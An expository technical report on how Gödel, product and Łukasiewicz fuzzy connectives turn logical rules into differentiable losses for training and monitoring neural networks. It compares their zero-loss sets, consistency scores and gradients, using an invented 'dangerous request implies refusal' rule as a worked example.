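# How the choice of fuzzy logic connectives changes what a soft constraint enforces

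## How does a logical rule become a number that a network can be trained on?

A soft constraint is a logical rule turned into a numerical score, so that a system can partly satisfy it. Researchers add soft constraints to the training of neural networks to teach them things that the training examples alone do not. They also use the scores to measure how well a trained network follows a rule. Computing a score requires replacing the words "and", "or", "not", "if-then" and "for all" with arithmetic. Fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true), has three standard sets of formulas for this, called Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz. All three match ordinary logic when every input is exactly 0 or 1. But a neural network's outputs are almost always between 0 and 1, where the three sets can score the same behaviour quite differently.

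### A rule as part of the loss

This report uses an invented rule as its running example: "if a request is dangerous, the reply refuses". The rule contains two predicates, or yes-or-no properties, to which a network assigns truth degrees: d for "the request is dangerous" and r for "the reply refuses". Suppose d = 0.7 and r = 0.4. Rounding them to 1 and 0 would give a violation, a dangerous request with no refusal, but would discard the intermediate truth degrees that training needs.

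A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, and a loss is a single number that is high when the network does badly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes the derivative of the loss L with respect to each parameter θ, moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

θ ← θ − ε · ∂L/∂θ

where ε is the size of the step. If the loss used rounded truth degrees, then nudging r from 0.4 to 0.41 would change nothing, the derivative would be zero, and the parameters would stay where they were. A usable rule loss has to respond to small changes in d and r.

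The rule loss depends on the network's parameters through the predicates' truth degrees. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to a parameter is a sum over predicates. Each term multiplies the effect of the predicate's truth degree on the loss by the effect of the parameter on that truth degree. The network's architecture determines how truth degrees respond to parameters. The formula for the rule determines how the loss responds to truth degrees, so the choice between Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz affects training through this formula. van Krieken (2024), in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, gives the example of a network that predicts a traffic light to be red and green at once. Training with the derivatives of a rule against this might lower the value for "red", even though nobody has labelled the image.

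A rule by itself says too little to train on, so in practice it joins an ordinary loss. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, write the combined objective as a weighted sum:

total loss = λ₁ · task loss + λ₂ · rule loss

The task loss is the loss the network would train on without the rule, typically cross-entropy, which measures the gap between the predicted probabilities and the true labels. The rule loss measures how far the outputs are from satisfying the rule. Its simplest form is 1 minus the rule's truth degree.

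The rule loss is appealing largely because it needs no labels. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) labelled only 1% of a set of handwritten digits, computed the task loss on those, and applied the rule loss to the rest. The weights of the two losses are hard to choose, though. In one experiment, the same researchers gave the rule loss a weight of 1 under most sets of formulas and 10 under the product set. Flinkow and colleagues decided that a hard-to-tune weight had made their earlier comparison unfair, and moved to a method that rebalances the two losses during training.

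The weight can also change during training. *Multitask Kernel-based Learning with Logic Constraints* (Diligenti, Gori and colleagues, 2010) applies rules to kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with stored examples. The objective has a term for fitting the labelled examples, a term that favours smooth functions, and a penalty for broken rules. Without the penalty the objective is convex, but with it gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum. Diligenti and colleagues therefore kept the rule weight at zero until the kernel machines had fitted the labelled examples, and only then added the penalty. Since labels and rules describe the same concepts, training on the labels first should bring the parameters near a good solution for both. They also preferred a separate penalty for each rule to one penalty for all the rules joined by "and", because separate penalties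 can have separate weights.

The same score is also useful after training. In *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020), any formula can serve as a query to a trained model, which returns the formula's truth degree. If the query runs over inputs that were absent from training, it returns one truth degree per input. A finished model can therefore be monitored by computing d and r for each request in a new batch and looking for cases where the rule scores low. Monitoring is weaker than a proof because it covers only the inputs tested. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) separates training towards a stated property from verification, which usually comes after training and aims to prove that the property holds.

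### The connectives

A connective is a function that computes "and", "or", "not" or "if-then" from truth degrees. Fuzzy logicians require the function for "and" to be a t-norm, which is a function T of two truth degrees that is commutative, associative and increasing in each input, and satisfies T(x, 1) = x.

Those conditions make every t-norm agree with ordinary "and" when both inputs are 0 or 1. T(1, 1) is 1 and T(0, 1) is 0 because combining a value with 1 leaves it unchanged, and T(0, 0) is 0 because it cannot exceed T(0, 1). The conditions also set an upper limit for fractional inputs. T(x, y) cannot exceed T(x, 1), which is x, and by symmetry it cannot exceed y. The Gödel t-norm returns the smaller input, so it is the largest possible t-norm. For inputs 0.7 and 0.4, it gives 0.4. The product t-norm multiplies the inputs and gives 0.28. The Łukasiewicz t-norm adds them, subtracts 1 and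 replaces any negative result with 0, which gives 0.1.

There are infinitely many other t-norms, but these three are special because every continuous t-norm is an "ordinal sum" of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*. Roughly, an ordinal sum places shrunken copies of the product and Łukasiewicz t-norms along the diagonal of the unit square and uses the minimum everywhere else.

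For "not", machine learning uses 1 − x. The fuzzy "or", or t-conorm, then follows from De Morgan's law, by which "x or y" means "not (not x and not y)":

S(x, y) = 1 − T(1 − x, 1 − y)

With the product t-norm this comes to 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), or x + y − x·y. For 0.7 and 0.4 the Gödel "or" gives 0.7, the product "or" 0.82, and the Łukasiewicz "or" reaches 1. That last value is a reminder that these numbers are not probabilities, even when the network's outputs started as such. van Krieken and colleagues point out that if an event has probability 0.5, "the event or the event" must still have probability 0.5, whereas the Łukasiewicz "or" returns 1. (Semantic loss, a different way of scoring a rule, does compute a probability.)

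"If-then" is the connective that matters most here, because most rules worth enforcing have an "if" part, the antecedent, and a "then" part, the consequent. Logicians define it in two ways. An S-implication uses the fact that "if x then y" means the same as "not x, or y" in ordinary logic, and computes S(1 − x, y), where S is the chosen "or". An R-implication uses the t-norm T, and its value is the largest truth degree b for which T(x, b) is at most y. This makes the rule as true as it can be without "x, and the rule" being truer than y.

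With the product t-norm, the implication's value is the largest b with x·b ≤ y. This is 1 if x is at most y, and y/x if x is larger. The Gödel t-norm also gives 1 when x is at most y. When x is larger, the minimum of x and b stays within y only if b does, so the value is y. With the Łukasiewicz t-norm, the condition x + b − 1 ≤ y gives b = 1 − x + y, capped at 1. Defining the implication as "not x or y" with the Łukasiewicz "or" gives the same formula, so the three sets of formulas yield five implications rather than six.

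| Connective | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y (t-norm) | min(x, y) | x·y | max(x + y − 1, 0) |
| x or y (t-conorm) | max(x, y) | x + y − x·y | min(x + y, 1) |
| if x then y (S-implication) | max(1 − x, y), the Kleene-Dienes implication | 1 − x + x·y, the Reichenbach implication | min(1 − x + y, 1) |
| if x then y (R-implication) | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y/x, the Goguen implication | min(1 − x + y, 1) |

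All three columns use 1 − x for "not", a machine-learning convention that logicians would not follow. In mathematical fuzzy logic, "not x" means "if x then false" and is computed with the R-implication. This equals 1 − x only in Łukasiewicz logic. In Gödel and product logic, it is 1 when x is exactly 0 and 0 otherwise, so a reply with r = 0.001 would make "the reply does not refuse" completely false. Affeldt and colleagues keep these native negations in their definitions. Van Krieken and colleagues use 1 − x throughout, on the grounds that it is continuous and intuitive and has simple derivatives. What machine-learning papers call the product or Gödel configuration therefore combines product or Gödel connectives with the Łukasiewicz negation.

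Most rules also contain an implicit "for all". For example, the reply should be a refusal for every dangerous request. An aggregator combines the rule's truth degrees in the separate cases into one value. The obvious aggregator applies the t-norm repeatedly, since "for all" joins the cases with "and". If a rule has truth degrees of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 in three cases, the Gödel aggregator returns the minimum, 0.4, and the product aggregator returns 0.324. The Łukasiewicz aggregator adds the values and subtracts one less than their number, which gives 0.2.

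With thousands of cases the product and Łukasiewicz values shrink towards zero unless nearly every case is close to 1, and for that reason many systems take the aggregator from elsewhere. One option is to sum the logarithms of the truth degrees. Badreddine and colleagues use a generalised mean of the errors,

1 − ((1/n) · Σ (1 − xᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

which is the plain average when p = 1 and approaches the minimum as p grows. In the three cases above it gives 0.73 for p = 1 and 0.64 for p = 2. A low p in effect turns "for all" into something nearer "for some", as they observe, and a high one into "for most". When the cases are too many to enumerate, the program samples a batch, and then the truth degree of the rule depends partly on which cases happened to be in it.

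### From formula to score

In an example from van Krieken and colleagues, a network is given an image of two objects and assigns 0.9 to "object 1 is a chair", 0.95 to "object 2 is part of object 1", 0.5 to "object 2 is a cushion" and 0.1 to "object 2 is an armrest". The rule is that any part of a chair is either a cushion or an armrest. With product connectives, the antecedent for this pair of objects is 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855, the consequent is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55, and the Reichenbach implication gives 0.615. The other pairings of the two objects have antecedents close to false, so they barely change the result, and multiplying all four together gives 0.612 for the whole rule. "Object 2 is a cushion" has the largest derivative of all the predicates, so a training step would push hardest to raise its value, which is probably the correction a person would make.

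For the same network and image, the formulas in the other two columns of the table give 0.5 with the Gödel connectives and the Kleene-Dienes implication, and 0.75 with the Łukasiewicz connectives.

The refusal rule has only one connective in it, which makes the source of the difference easier to see. At d = 0.7 and r = 0.4:

- Kleene-Dienes takes the larger of 1 − 0.7 and 0.4, which is 0.4.
- The Gödel R-implication also gives 0.4, the value of the consequent, since d exceeds r.
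- Goguen gives 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57.
- Reichenbach gives 1 − 0.7 + 0.28, or 0.58.
- Łukasiewicz gives 1 − 0.7 + 0.4, or 0.7.

The tie between the two Gödel implications and the near-tie between Goguen and Reichenbach are coincidences of these particular numbers. If r drops to 0 and d stays at 0.7, the Gödel R-implication and Goguen fall to 0, while the other three return 0.3.

If d = 1, all five formulas reduce to r, so when a request is certainly dangerous, the rule is exactly as true as the refusal. If d = 0, all five return 1, whatever the reply. Setting r to 0 or 1 as well gives the ordinary truth table, in which the rule is false only for a dangerous request with no refusal. The five implications therefore disagree only when d is strictly between 0 and 1, meaning that the network's output leaves some uncertainty about whether the request is dangerous.

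The gap between 0.4 and 0.7 matters less for training than for monitoring, because gradient descent responds to the slope of the truth degree, while monitoring uses only its level. For reasoning, Badreddine and colleagues count a formula as true once its truth degree reaches a chosen threshold between 0.5 and 1. With a threshold of 0.6, this reply would satisfy the refusal rule under the Łukasiewicz implication and violate it under the other four.

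### Where the connectives come from

None of these formulas was designed for learning. Jan Łukasiewicz introduced a logic with three truth values in 1920, extended it to infinitely many values in 1922, and gave it an axiomatic treatment with Alfred Tarski in 1930. The minimum is associated with Gödel because of his 1932 proof that no finite truth table can capture intuitionistic logic, a stricter relative of classical logic. Michael Dummett turned this work into a logic in its own right in 1959. Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, which assign each element a degree of membership, in 1965, and their main early use was in engineering.

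Petr Hájek's 1998 monograph made fuzzy logic a branch of mathematical logic, with t-norms at its centre and R-implications as the standard "if-then". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of the motivation for t-norms other than the minimum was the intuition that a conclusion may be less certain if a partly true assumption is used twice instead of once. S-implications got less attention, and an earlier edition of the encyclopedia's *Fuzzy Logic* entry describes them as "logically less interesting".

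Fuzzy logic entered machine learning through two main lines of work. One, by Diligenti and colleagues, became known as semantic-based regularisation. They chose the product t-norm, while noting that others would also work. Their formula for a rule of the form "not d, or r" is 1 − d·(1 − r), which is the Reichenbach implication, so their penalty in the running example would be 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.42. *On a Convex Logic Fragment for Learning and Reasoning* (2018) describes the goal of semantic-based regularisation as finding the smoothest functions that satisfy the constraints.

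The other line began with *Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016), which represented objects as lists of numbers and predicates as neural networks that map those lists to truth degrees. This turns a first-order formula, with its "for all" and "there exists", into a function that a deep-learning library can differentiate. Early versions of the system used Łukasiewicz logic. By the 2020 version, Badreddine and colleagues had switched to the product connectives with the Reichenbach implication and mean-type aggregators. They gave gradients as the reason, since van Krieken and colleagues had found that many fuzzy connectives, including some of the best known, are badly suited to gradient descent.

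## Which outputs count as fully satisfying a rule?

When a rule's truth degree reaches 1, its loss is zero and it no longer contributes to training. The outputs for which this happens form the rule's zero-loss set. Every choice of connectives gives the same set when outputs are exactly 0 or 1, but the sets differ a great deal for outputs in between. Under some connectives, a network can fully satisfy a rule with every output at 0.5.

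### Ordering and commitment

In the refusal rule, d is the truth value of "the request is dangerous" and r is the truth value of "the reply refuses". The Kleene-Dienes implication, which is the larger of 1 − d and r, and Reichenbach's, which is 1 − d·(1 − r), both equal 1 only if d = 0 or r = 1. On a unit square with axes d and r, these zero-loss points form two edges, which have no area.

The Łukasiewicz implication, min(1 − d + r, 1), equals 1 exactly when d ≤ r, and so do the Goguen implication and the Gödel R-implication. The zero-loss set for all three is therefore half of the square. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) proves that the same holds for every R-implication whose t-norm meets a mild continuity condition. The value of an R-implication is the largest b for which T(d, b) ≤ r, and since T(d, 1) = d, that b is 1 exactly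 when d ≤ r.

The R-implications, including Łukasiewicz, are fully satisfied whenever the refusal is at least as true as the danger. Kleene-Dienes and Reichenbach are fully satisfied only if the request is certainly harmless or the reply certainly refuses. When danger (d) and refusal (r) are both 0.5, the R-implications give 1, Reichenbach gives 0.75, and Kleene-Dienes gives 0.5. A network that output 0.5 for both predicates on every request would therefore get a perfect score under the three R-implications.

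The ordering may not be too lenient if the truth degrees are probabilities. If every dangerous request gets a refusal, then a refusal must be at least as probable as danger, but nothing else follows about the two probabilities. Two values of 0.5 are compatible with a rule that holds without exception, because the refusals may fall on exactly the dangerous requests, though they may also fall on exactly the harmless ones. The Łukasiewicz value is the highest probability that "not dangerous, or refuses" could have, given d and r. Reichenbach's value is its probability if the two predicates are independent.

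*A fuzzy loss for ontology classification* (2024) uses the Reichenbach implication to teach a classifier that every member of class A also belongs to class B. The penalty is a·(1 − b), where a and b are the classifier's outputs for A and B. If an item has an even chance of belonging to A and can belong to B only by belonging to A, the correct output is 0.5 for both classes, yet it receives a penalty of 0.25.

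Van Krieken and colleagues worry that an R-implication can count a rule as fully satisfied too early. If a network gives 0.499 to "raven" and 0.5 to "black", both predictions are uncertain and the network probably has more to learn, but an R-implication already makes "ravens are black" fully true.

The condition d ≤ r is useful if the outputs are later rounded using a single cut-off. The rounded outputs then obey the rule wherever the cut-off lies, because if d passes, r does too. This can fail with separate cut-offs. If 0.3 is enough to count as dangerous but a refusal needs 0.5, then d = r = 0.4 has zero loss, but the rounded outputs break the rule.

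Classifiers usually can't fully satisfy a rule under Kleene-Dienes or Reichenbach, because that requires an output of exactly 0 or 1. Their outputs tend to come from a sigmoid or softmax function, which approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them, so the loss shrinks but never becomes zero.

The three R-implications differ when d slightly exceeds r. At d = 0.5 and r = 0.49, Łukasiewicz gives 0.99 and Goguen gives 0.98, but Gödel drops from 1 to 0.49. Because of this jump, the Gödel R-implication fails the differentiability requirement that Medina Grespan and colleagues set, so they use the Kleene-Dienes implication for Gödel logic instead.

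The three logics also differ when the antecedent has several parts. Take the rule "if the request is dangerous and the user means harm, the reply refuses", with both conditions at 0.6. The smallest r that brings the loss to zero is the truth degree of the antecedent, which is 0.6 under Gödel, 0.36 under product and 0.2 under Łukasiewicz. A third condition at 0.6 would lower the Łukasiewicz antecedent to 0, and any reply would then fully satisfy the rule.

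### "Or" and undecided outputs

The choice of t-norm doesn't change which outputs fully satisfy an "and". No t-norm exceeds its smaller input, so "a and b" is fully true only when both parts are. Likewise, "for all" is fully true only when every instance is, whether the aggregator is a repeated t-norm or a generalised mean.

Under the Gödel and product formulas, an "or" is fully true only when at least one part is exactly 1. The Łukasiewicz formula adds the truth degrees and caps the sum at 1, so two parts are enough if they sum to at least 1. With more parts, each can be smaller. For example, "The image shows a 0, or a 1, or a 2", and so on up to 9, is fully true when each of the ten digits gets 0.1, even though a threshold of 0.5 would select none of them.

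Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015) built a modelling language on this sum in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*. They write each rule as a clause, a list of predicates and negated predicates joined by "or". The refusal rule becomes "not dangerous, or refuses". A clause's truth degree is the sum of the truth degrees of its parts, capped at 1. So every clause with two or more parts is fully true when all the predicates are at 0.5. A thousand such clauses would have zero loss at that point even if no assignment of true and false could satisfy them all.

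This matters most for rules that call for a decision. One way to write "exactly one of a and b" is (a or b) and (not a or not b). At a = b = 0.5:

- Under Gödel, each "or" gives 0.5, and the smaller of the two is 0.5.
- Under product, each "or" gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, and 0.75 · 0.75 = 0.5625.
- Under Łukasiewicz, each "or" gives 1, and so does the whole formula.

Under Łukasiewicz, the first half of the formula is fully true when a + b ≥ 1, and the second when a + b ≤ 1. The loss is therefore zero everywhere on the line a + b = 1, so a network that outputs 0.5 for both a and b has the same loss as one that outputs 1 for the correct option and 0 for the other. Under Gödel and product, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach a truth degree of 1. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) raises the Gödel score to 0.9 and the product score to 0.83, while the Łukasiewicz score stays at 1.

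Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) met this problem with handwritten digits in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. They wanted a network to learn from unlabelled images using the rule that exactly one of the ten digits is present, and as a baseline they tried two Łukasiewicz versions of that rule. One was always equal to 1. The other, a ten-digit version of the formula above, stayed within 0.01 of 1, and tuning did not produce a useful signal from it. A likely explanation is that when the ten outputs sum to 1, as softmax outputs do, "at least one" is fully true, and so is "not both" for every pair, since no two outputs can sum to more than 1.

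This is less of a problem for Bach and colleagues. Some of their truth degrees stand for continuous quantities such as similarity, where 0.5 is a definite answer. When the predicates really are true or false, a fractional solution can be an intermediate step towards a true-or-false one. Their objective is the same as a known relaxation of MAX SAT, the problem of finding the true-or-false assignment that satisfies the greatest total weight of clauses. Goemans and Williamson showed in 1994 that rounding the fractional solution at random gives an expected weight of at least three quarters of the best possible. For "exactly one" with a and b both at 0.5, rounding each by a coin flip satisfies each clause three times out of four. A further procedure fixes the predicates one at a time, so once a is true, it chooses false for b. This breaks the tie outside the loss, and ordinary network training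 includes no such step.

### The same rule in other words

"Exactly one" can also be written as (a and not b) or (not a and b), which is equivalent to the earlier formula in ordinary logic. Under Łukasiewicz, "a and not b" equals a − b when a is larger and 0 otherwise, so the whole formula equals the distance between a and b. At 0.5 and 0.5 that distance is 0, so outputs that fully satisfy the earlier formula completely violate this one. The zero-loss set shrinks from a line to its two end points.

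The table gives this and two other examples, using the S-implication in each logic.

| Formula | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a or b) and (not a or not b), both at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| (a and not b) or (not a and b), both at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0 |
| p, at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| p and p, at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| if a then (b and c), all at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
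| (if a then b) and (if a then c), all at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 1 |

The same outputs fully satisfy "p and p" and "p", but under the product and Łukasiewicz connectives, "p and p" has a lower truth degree than "p" whenever the truth degree of p is strictly between 0 and 1. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the truth degree, "p and p" has twice the loss of "p" under product. Under Łukasiewicz, if p has truth degree 0.8, repeating it doubles the shortfall from 1 from 0.2 to 0.4, and five copies bring the truth degree to 0. Repeating a condition in a rule therefore gives it extra weight, even if the rule's author didn't intend that.

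The minimum is the only t-norm for which repeating an input makes no difference. Suppose T(x, x) = x for every x, and take any y larger than x. Then T(x, y) is at least T(x, x), which is x. No t-norm can exceed its smaller input, so T(x, y) must be x.

The last two rows of the table show what is probably the more common mistake, which is treating one rule with two requirements as equivalent to two separate rules. With every truth degree at 0.5 under Łukasiewicz, "If the request is dangerous, the reply refuses and explains why" is only half true, while separate rules for refusing and explaining are both fully true.

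When all the connectives come from one logic, some classically equivalent formulas get equal truth degrees, such as the two sides of De Morgan's laws, but others do not, as the product and Łukasiewicz columns show. Van Krieken and colleagues are therefore too general when they write that the largest benefit of using one logic is that classically equivalent formulas get equal truth degrees.

For product connectives with the Reichenbach implication, van Krieken later identified a class of formulas that avoids the problem. If no predicate occurs more than once for the same objects, the truth degree is the exact probability of the formula for independent predicates, so any two equivalent wordings of this kind must agree. The refusal rule qualifies. "Exactly one" does not, because "and", "or" and "not" cannot express it without repeating a and b. (Semantic loss gives all equivalent wordings the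 same score by construction.)

Rewording a rule can change its score under the Goguen implication and the Gödel R-implication, even without repetition. The refusal rule is equivalent to "if the reply does not refuse, the request is not dangerous". At d = 0.7 and r = 0.4, this version lowers the Goguen score from 0.57 to 0.5 and the Gödel score from 0.4 to 0.3. The other three implications give both versions the same score. Under each of the five implications, both versions have the same zero-loss set.

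### Do logical truths score 1?

A tautology is a formula that ordinary logic makes true whatever the truth values of its parts. One might expect its truth degree to be 1 for every input, and Medina Grespan and colleagues measure how nearly this is so. They define the consistency of a tautology τ as its average truth degree over all inputs:

consistency(τ) = ∫₀¹ … ∫₀¹ τ(x₁, …, xₙ) dx₁ … dxₙ

For "if a then a", the Reichenbach implication gives 1 − a + a², which averages about 0.83 as a ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Kleene-Dienes gives the larger of 1 − a and a, which averages 0.75. Every R-implication gives 1 here, as it does whenever the antecedent's truth value is no greater than the consequent's.

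Medina Grespan and colleagues took their tautologies from the axioms of a standard proof system and from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. Flinkow and colleagues recomputed the measure for 22 of them and got averages of 0.93 for Łukasiewicz, 0.87 for Goguen, 0.79 for product with Reichenbach (0.78 on their poster), 0.75 for Kleene-Dienes and 0.60 for Gödel with its R-implication.

The Gödel figure is misleadingly low because Flinkow and colleagues define that implication as 1 if x < y, while the standard definition has x ≤ y. Under their definition, "if p then p" scores p instead of 1, which matters because many tautologies compare a formula with itself. The law of double negation, for instance, gets 0.50 in their results and should get 1. With the standard definition, the average over the same 22 tautologies is about 0.91. Flinkow and colleagues cited the Gödel result as a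 reason not to conclude that R-implications are generally more consistent than S-implications. With the correction, all three R-implications score higher than both Kleene-Dienes and Reichenbach.

It is less clear that a high score is desirable. The argument for it is that a tautology rules nothing out, so no output should incur a penalty for it. Under product connectives, "a or not a" has a loss of a·(1 − a), which is greatest at 0.5, so adding this formula to the training objective would push a towards 0 or 1. Under Łukasiewicz connectives, the loss is always 0, so adding the formula would have no effect.

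But R-implications score high because their zero-loss sets are large, and those same sets include undecided outputs. Consistency also doesn't measure whether a formula that can be false scores low when it should. The average of the ordinary rule "if p then q" over all inputs, computed the same way, is 0.83 for Łukasiewicz, 0.75 for Goguen and Reichenbach, and 0.67 for the two Gödel implications. So Łukasiewicz gives high scores to rules in general, including those that are not tautologies. The Weber implication, which van Krieken and colleagues include in their survey, is an extreme case because it equals 1 whenever the antecedent is below 1. It gives "if p then p" a consistency of 1, but "if p then q" also averages 1.

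A related measure has a similar weakness. Medina Grespan and colleagues treat a data set as one long conjunction of labelled facts and measure how nearly a conjunction is equivalent to itself. With Reichenbach, the score is 0.75 for two predicates and approaches 1 as the number of predicates grows. The score rises simply because the product of many random truth degrees is close to 0, and "false if and only if false" is true.

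Flinkow and colleagues call consistency only an indicator, because it depends on which tautologies one picks. It also weights all inputs equally, though a trained network's outputs may well cluster near 0 and 1, where the logics agree. In the training experiments of Medina Grespan and colleagues, Goguen did better than Łukasiewicz, even though Łukasiewicz is more consistent.

If truth degrees are read as probabilities, no connective can return the correct probability for every formula, because its only inputs are the truth degrees. Suppose a and b are independent events, each with probability 0.5. Then "a or not a" has probability 1, "a or b" has probability 0.75 and "a or a" has probability 0.5. The inputs to the disjunction are 0.5 and 0.5 in all three cases, so it must return the same value each time. Łukasiewicz disjunction returns 1, product 0.75 and Gödel 0.5, so each is correct for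 only one of the three formulas.

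## Which predictions does the training signal reach?

When the loss is 1 minus a rule's truth degree, gradient descent pushes each predicate up in proportion to the derivative of that truth degree with respect to the predicate. If the derivative is zero, the predicate gets no push, however wrong it is. A badly broken rule can therefore leave the network unchanged, just as a fully satisfied one does, if small changes in the predictions don't affect the rule's truth degree.

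### Derivatives of "and" and "or"

The table gives the derivatives with respect to x. Those with respect to y follow by swapping the two letters.

| Formula | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 if x < y, 0 if x > y | y | 1 if x + y > 1, 0 if x + y < 1 |
| x or y | 1 if x > y, 0 if x < y | 1 − y | 1 if x + y < 1, 0 if x + y > 1 |

Suppose that the reply to a dangerous request should refuse, explain why and suggest a safe alternative, and that a network gives these three predicates truth degrees of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2.

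- Under Gödel, the conjunction has a truth degree of 0.2 and the derivatives are (0, 0, 1).
- Under product, it has a truth degree of 0.144 and the derivatives are (0.16, 0.18, 0.72).
- Under Łukasiewicz, 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 − 2 is negative, so the truth degree is 0 and the derivatives are (0, 0, 0).

The Gödel signal goes entirely to the missing suggestion. Once the suggestion's truth degree passes 0.8, the explanation has the lowest truth degree and gets the signal instead. Van Krieken and colleagues call a function single-passing if at most one of its inputs has a nonzero derivative at a time, and they prove that any composition of such functions is also single-passing. The signal follows a single path from the outer function through the subformulas to one predicate. A rule built only from the minimum, the maximum and 1 − x therefore trains one predicate per step, though the program has to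 compute all of them to determine which one. The signal does not weaken along the path, since every derivative on it has size 1.

A prediction can change even when the rule's derivative with respect to it is zero. The three predicates share the network's parameters, so a step that raises "suggests an alternative" can lower "refuses" as a side effect. Under Gödel, "refuses" could fall from 0.9 to 0.3 without the rule counteracting the fall, as long as "suggests an alternative" stayed lower still. The product formula would push "refuses" up slightly throughout.

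Under product, each predicate's derivative is the product of the others, which equals the whole product divided by the predicate's own truth degree. The lowest predicate therefore has the largest derivative, and one at 0.2 has a derivative 4.5 times larger than one at 0.9. The weakness is that the derivatives are small when several predicates are low together. With all three at 0.9, each derivative is 0.81, and with all three at 0.1, it is 0.01, so the signal is weakest when the conjunction is furthest from true. Van Krieken and colleagues consider this a poor way to learn.

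Łukasiewicz treats the predicates alike. If the suggestion had a truth degree of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the conjunction would be at 0.1 and all three derivatives would be 1, so the refusal at 0.9 would get as strong a push as the suggestion at 0.4. If the suggestion is below 0.3, none of them gets any. This is a vanishing gradient, meaning a derivative of zero over a whole region of inputs. In this region the conjunction is completely false, the loss is at its maximum, and no small change in the predictions lowers it. (Both Gödel and Łukasiewicz therefore lack the property of shadow-lifting, which requires that raising any one part always raises the whole.)

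The derivatives of "or" determine which alternative the network settles on. In the chair example, the network gave 0.5 to "cushion" and 0.1 to "armrest", and one of them had to be true. Suppose we adjusted the two truth degrees directly, following the derivatives in very small steps until "cushion or armrest" was fully true. With the Gödel "or", only the larger degree would rise, and they would end at 1 and 0.1. With the product "or", both would rise, the larger one faster, and they would end at 1 and 0.25. With the Łukasiewicz "or", both would rise at the same rate until they summed to 1, at 0.7 and 0.3.

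A negated "and" works the same way in reverse. If a network gives 0.9 to "the light is red" and 0.6 to "the light is green", a rule forbidding both lowers only "green" under Gödel. Under product, it lowers "green" at a rate of 0.9 and "red" at a rate of 0.6. Gödel and product both favour the more confident prediction, which seems reasonable when there is no label. Łukasiewicz lowers the two equally until they sum to 1.

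### Two ways to get stuck

Van Krieken and colleagues also tested the connectives on small formulas without a network. They set a, b and c to random values, then used gradient ascent to increase the formula's truth degree. With Gödel connectives, gradient ascent on "(a or b) and (not a or c)" reached a global optimum from 88.8% of starting points. With Łukasiewicz connectives, it reached one for "(a and b) or (c and not a)" from 83.5%. The formulas differ, so these percentages do not show which connectives are better.

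Training on the Gödel formula fails, for example, when it starts from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. Here "a or b" is 0.4 and "not a or c" is 0.6, so the whole signal goes to a, which rises. Just past 0.5, "not a" becomes the limiting value, and the signal pushes a back down. From then on a hovers around 0.5, while b and c get no signal. The formula would be fully true at a = 0 and b = 1, or at a = 1 and c = 1, but the procedure never reaches either solution. For very small steps, the calculated failure rate is exactly one starting point in eight (12.5%), which is close to the observed rate of 11.2%.

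Runs that fail with the Łukasiewicz connectives never leave their starting points, because all the derivatives there are 0. At a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, for example, "a and b" and "c and not a" are both 0, and so are their derivatives. The same is true whenever a + b is below 1 and c is below a. Those points make up one sixth (16.7%) of the cube of possible starts, and the observed failure rate was 16.5%.

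Van Krieken and colleagues note that Gödel always succeeds on the formula where Łukasiewicz fails. Łukasiewicz also always succeeds on the formula where Gödel gets stuck, because the formula's truth degree under Łukasiewicz is a concave function of a, b and c, which has no local peak below the highest one. But Łukasiewicz can succeed while leaving the values undecided. From the start at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, very small steps lead to about 0.43, 0.57 and 0.43, where the formula is already fully true.

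### From a few predicates to "for all"

A "for all" over many cases makes each of these weaknesses worse. If the error of a case is 1 minus its truth degree, the Łukasiewicz aggregator is 1 minus the sum of the errors, or 0 if that is negative. Its gradient is nonzero only when the errors sum to less than 1. For two cases, this region is a triangle that covers half of the unit square. For three, it is a pyramid that covers a sixth of the cube. The region for n cases is a pyramid of height 1 whose base is the region for n − 1 cases, and the volume of an n-dimensional pyramid is its base times its height divided by n. The fraction of inputs with a nonzero gradient is therefore 1/n!, as van Krieken and colleagues prove, which is about 3 in 10 million for ten cases.

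A network's outputs are not spread evenly, so it is more practical to state the condition in terms of the average truth degree, which must exceed 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.9 for ten cases and 0.999 for a thousand. A well-trained network might meet it on small batches, but the training signal is least useful by then.

Other t-norms that cut off at 0 have milder forms of the same problem. For example, the nilpotent minimum equals the minimum if the two lowest inputs sum to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. With n inputs, its gradient is nonzero on 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the input space, or 1/512 when n = 10.

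The Łukasiewicz "there exists" also has a nonzero gradient on only 1/n! of its inputs. Here the gradient is zero on the rest because the formula already counts as fully true, as with the ten digits at 0.1 each.

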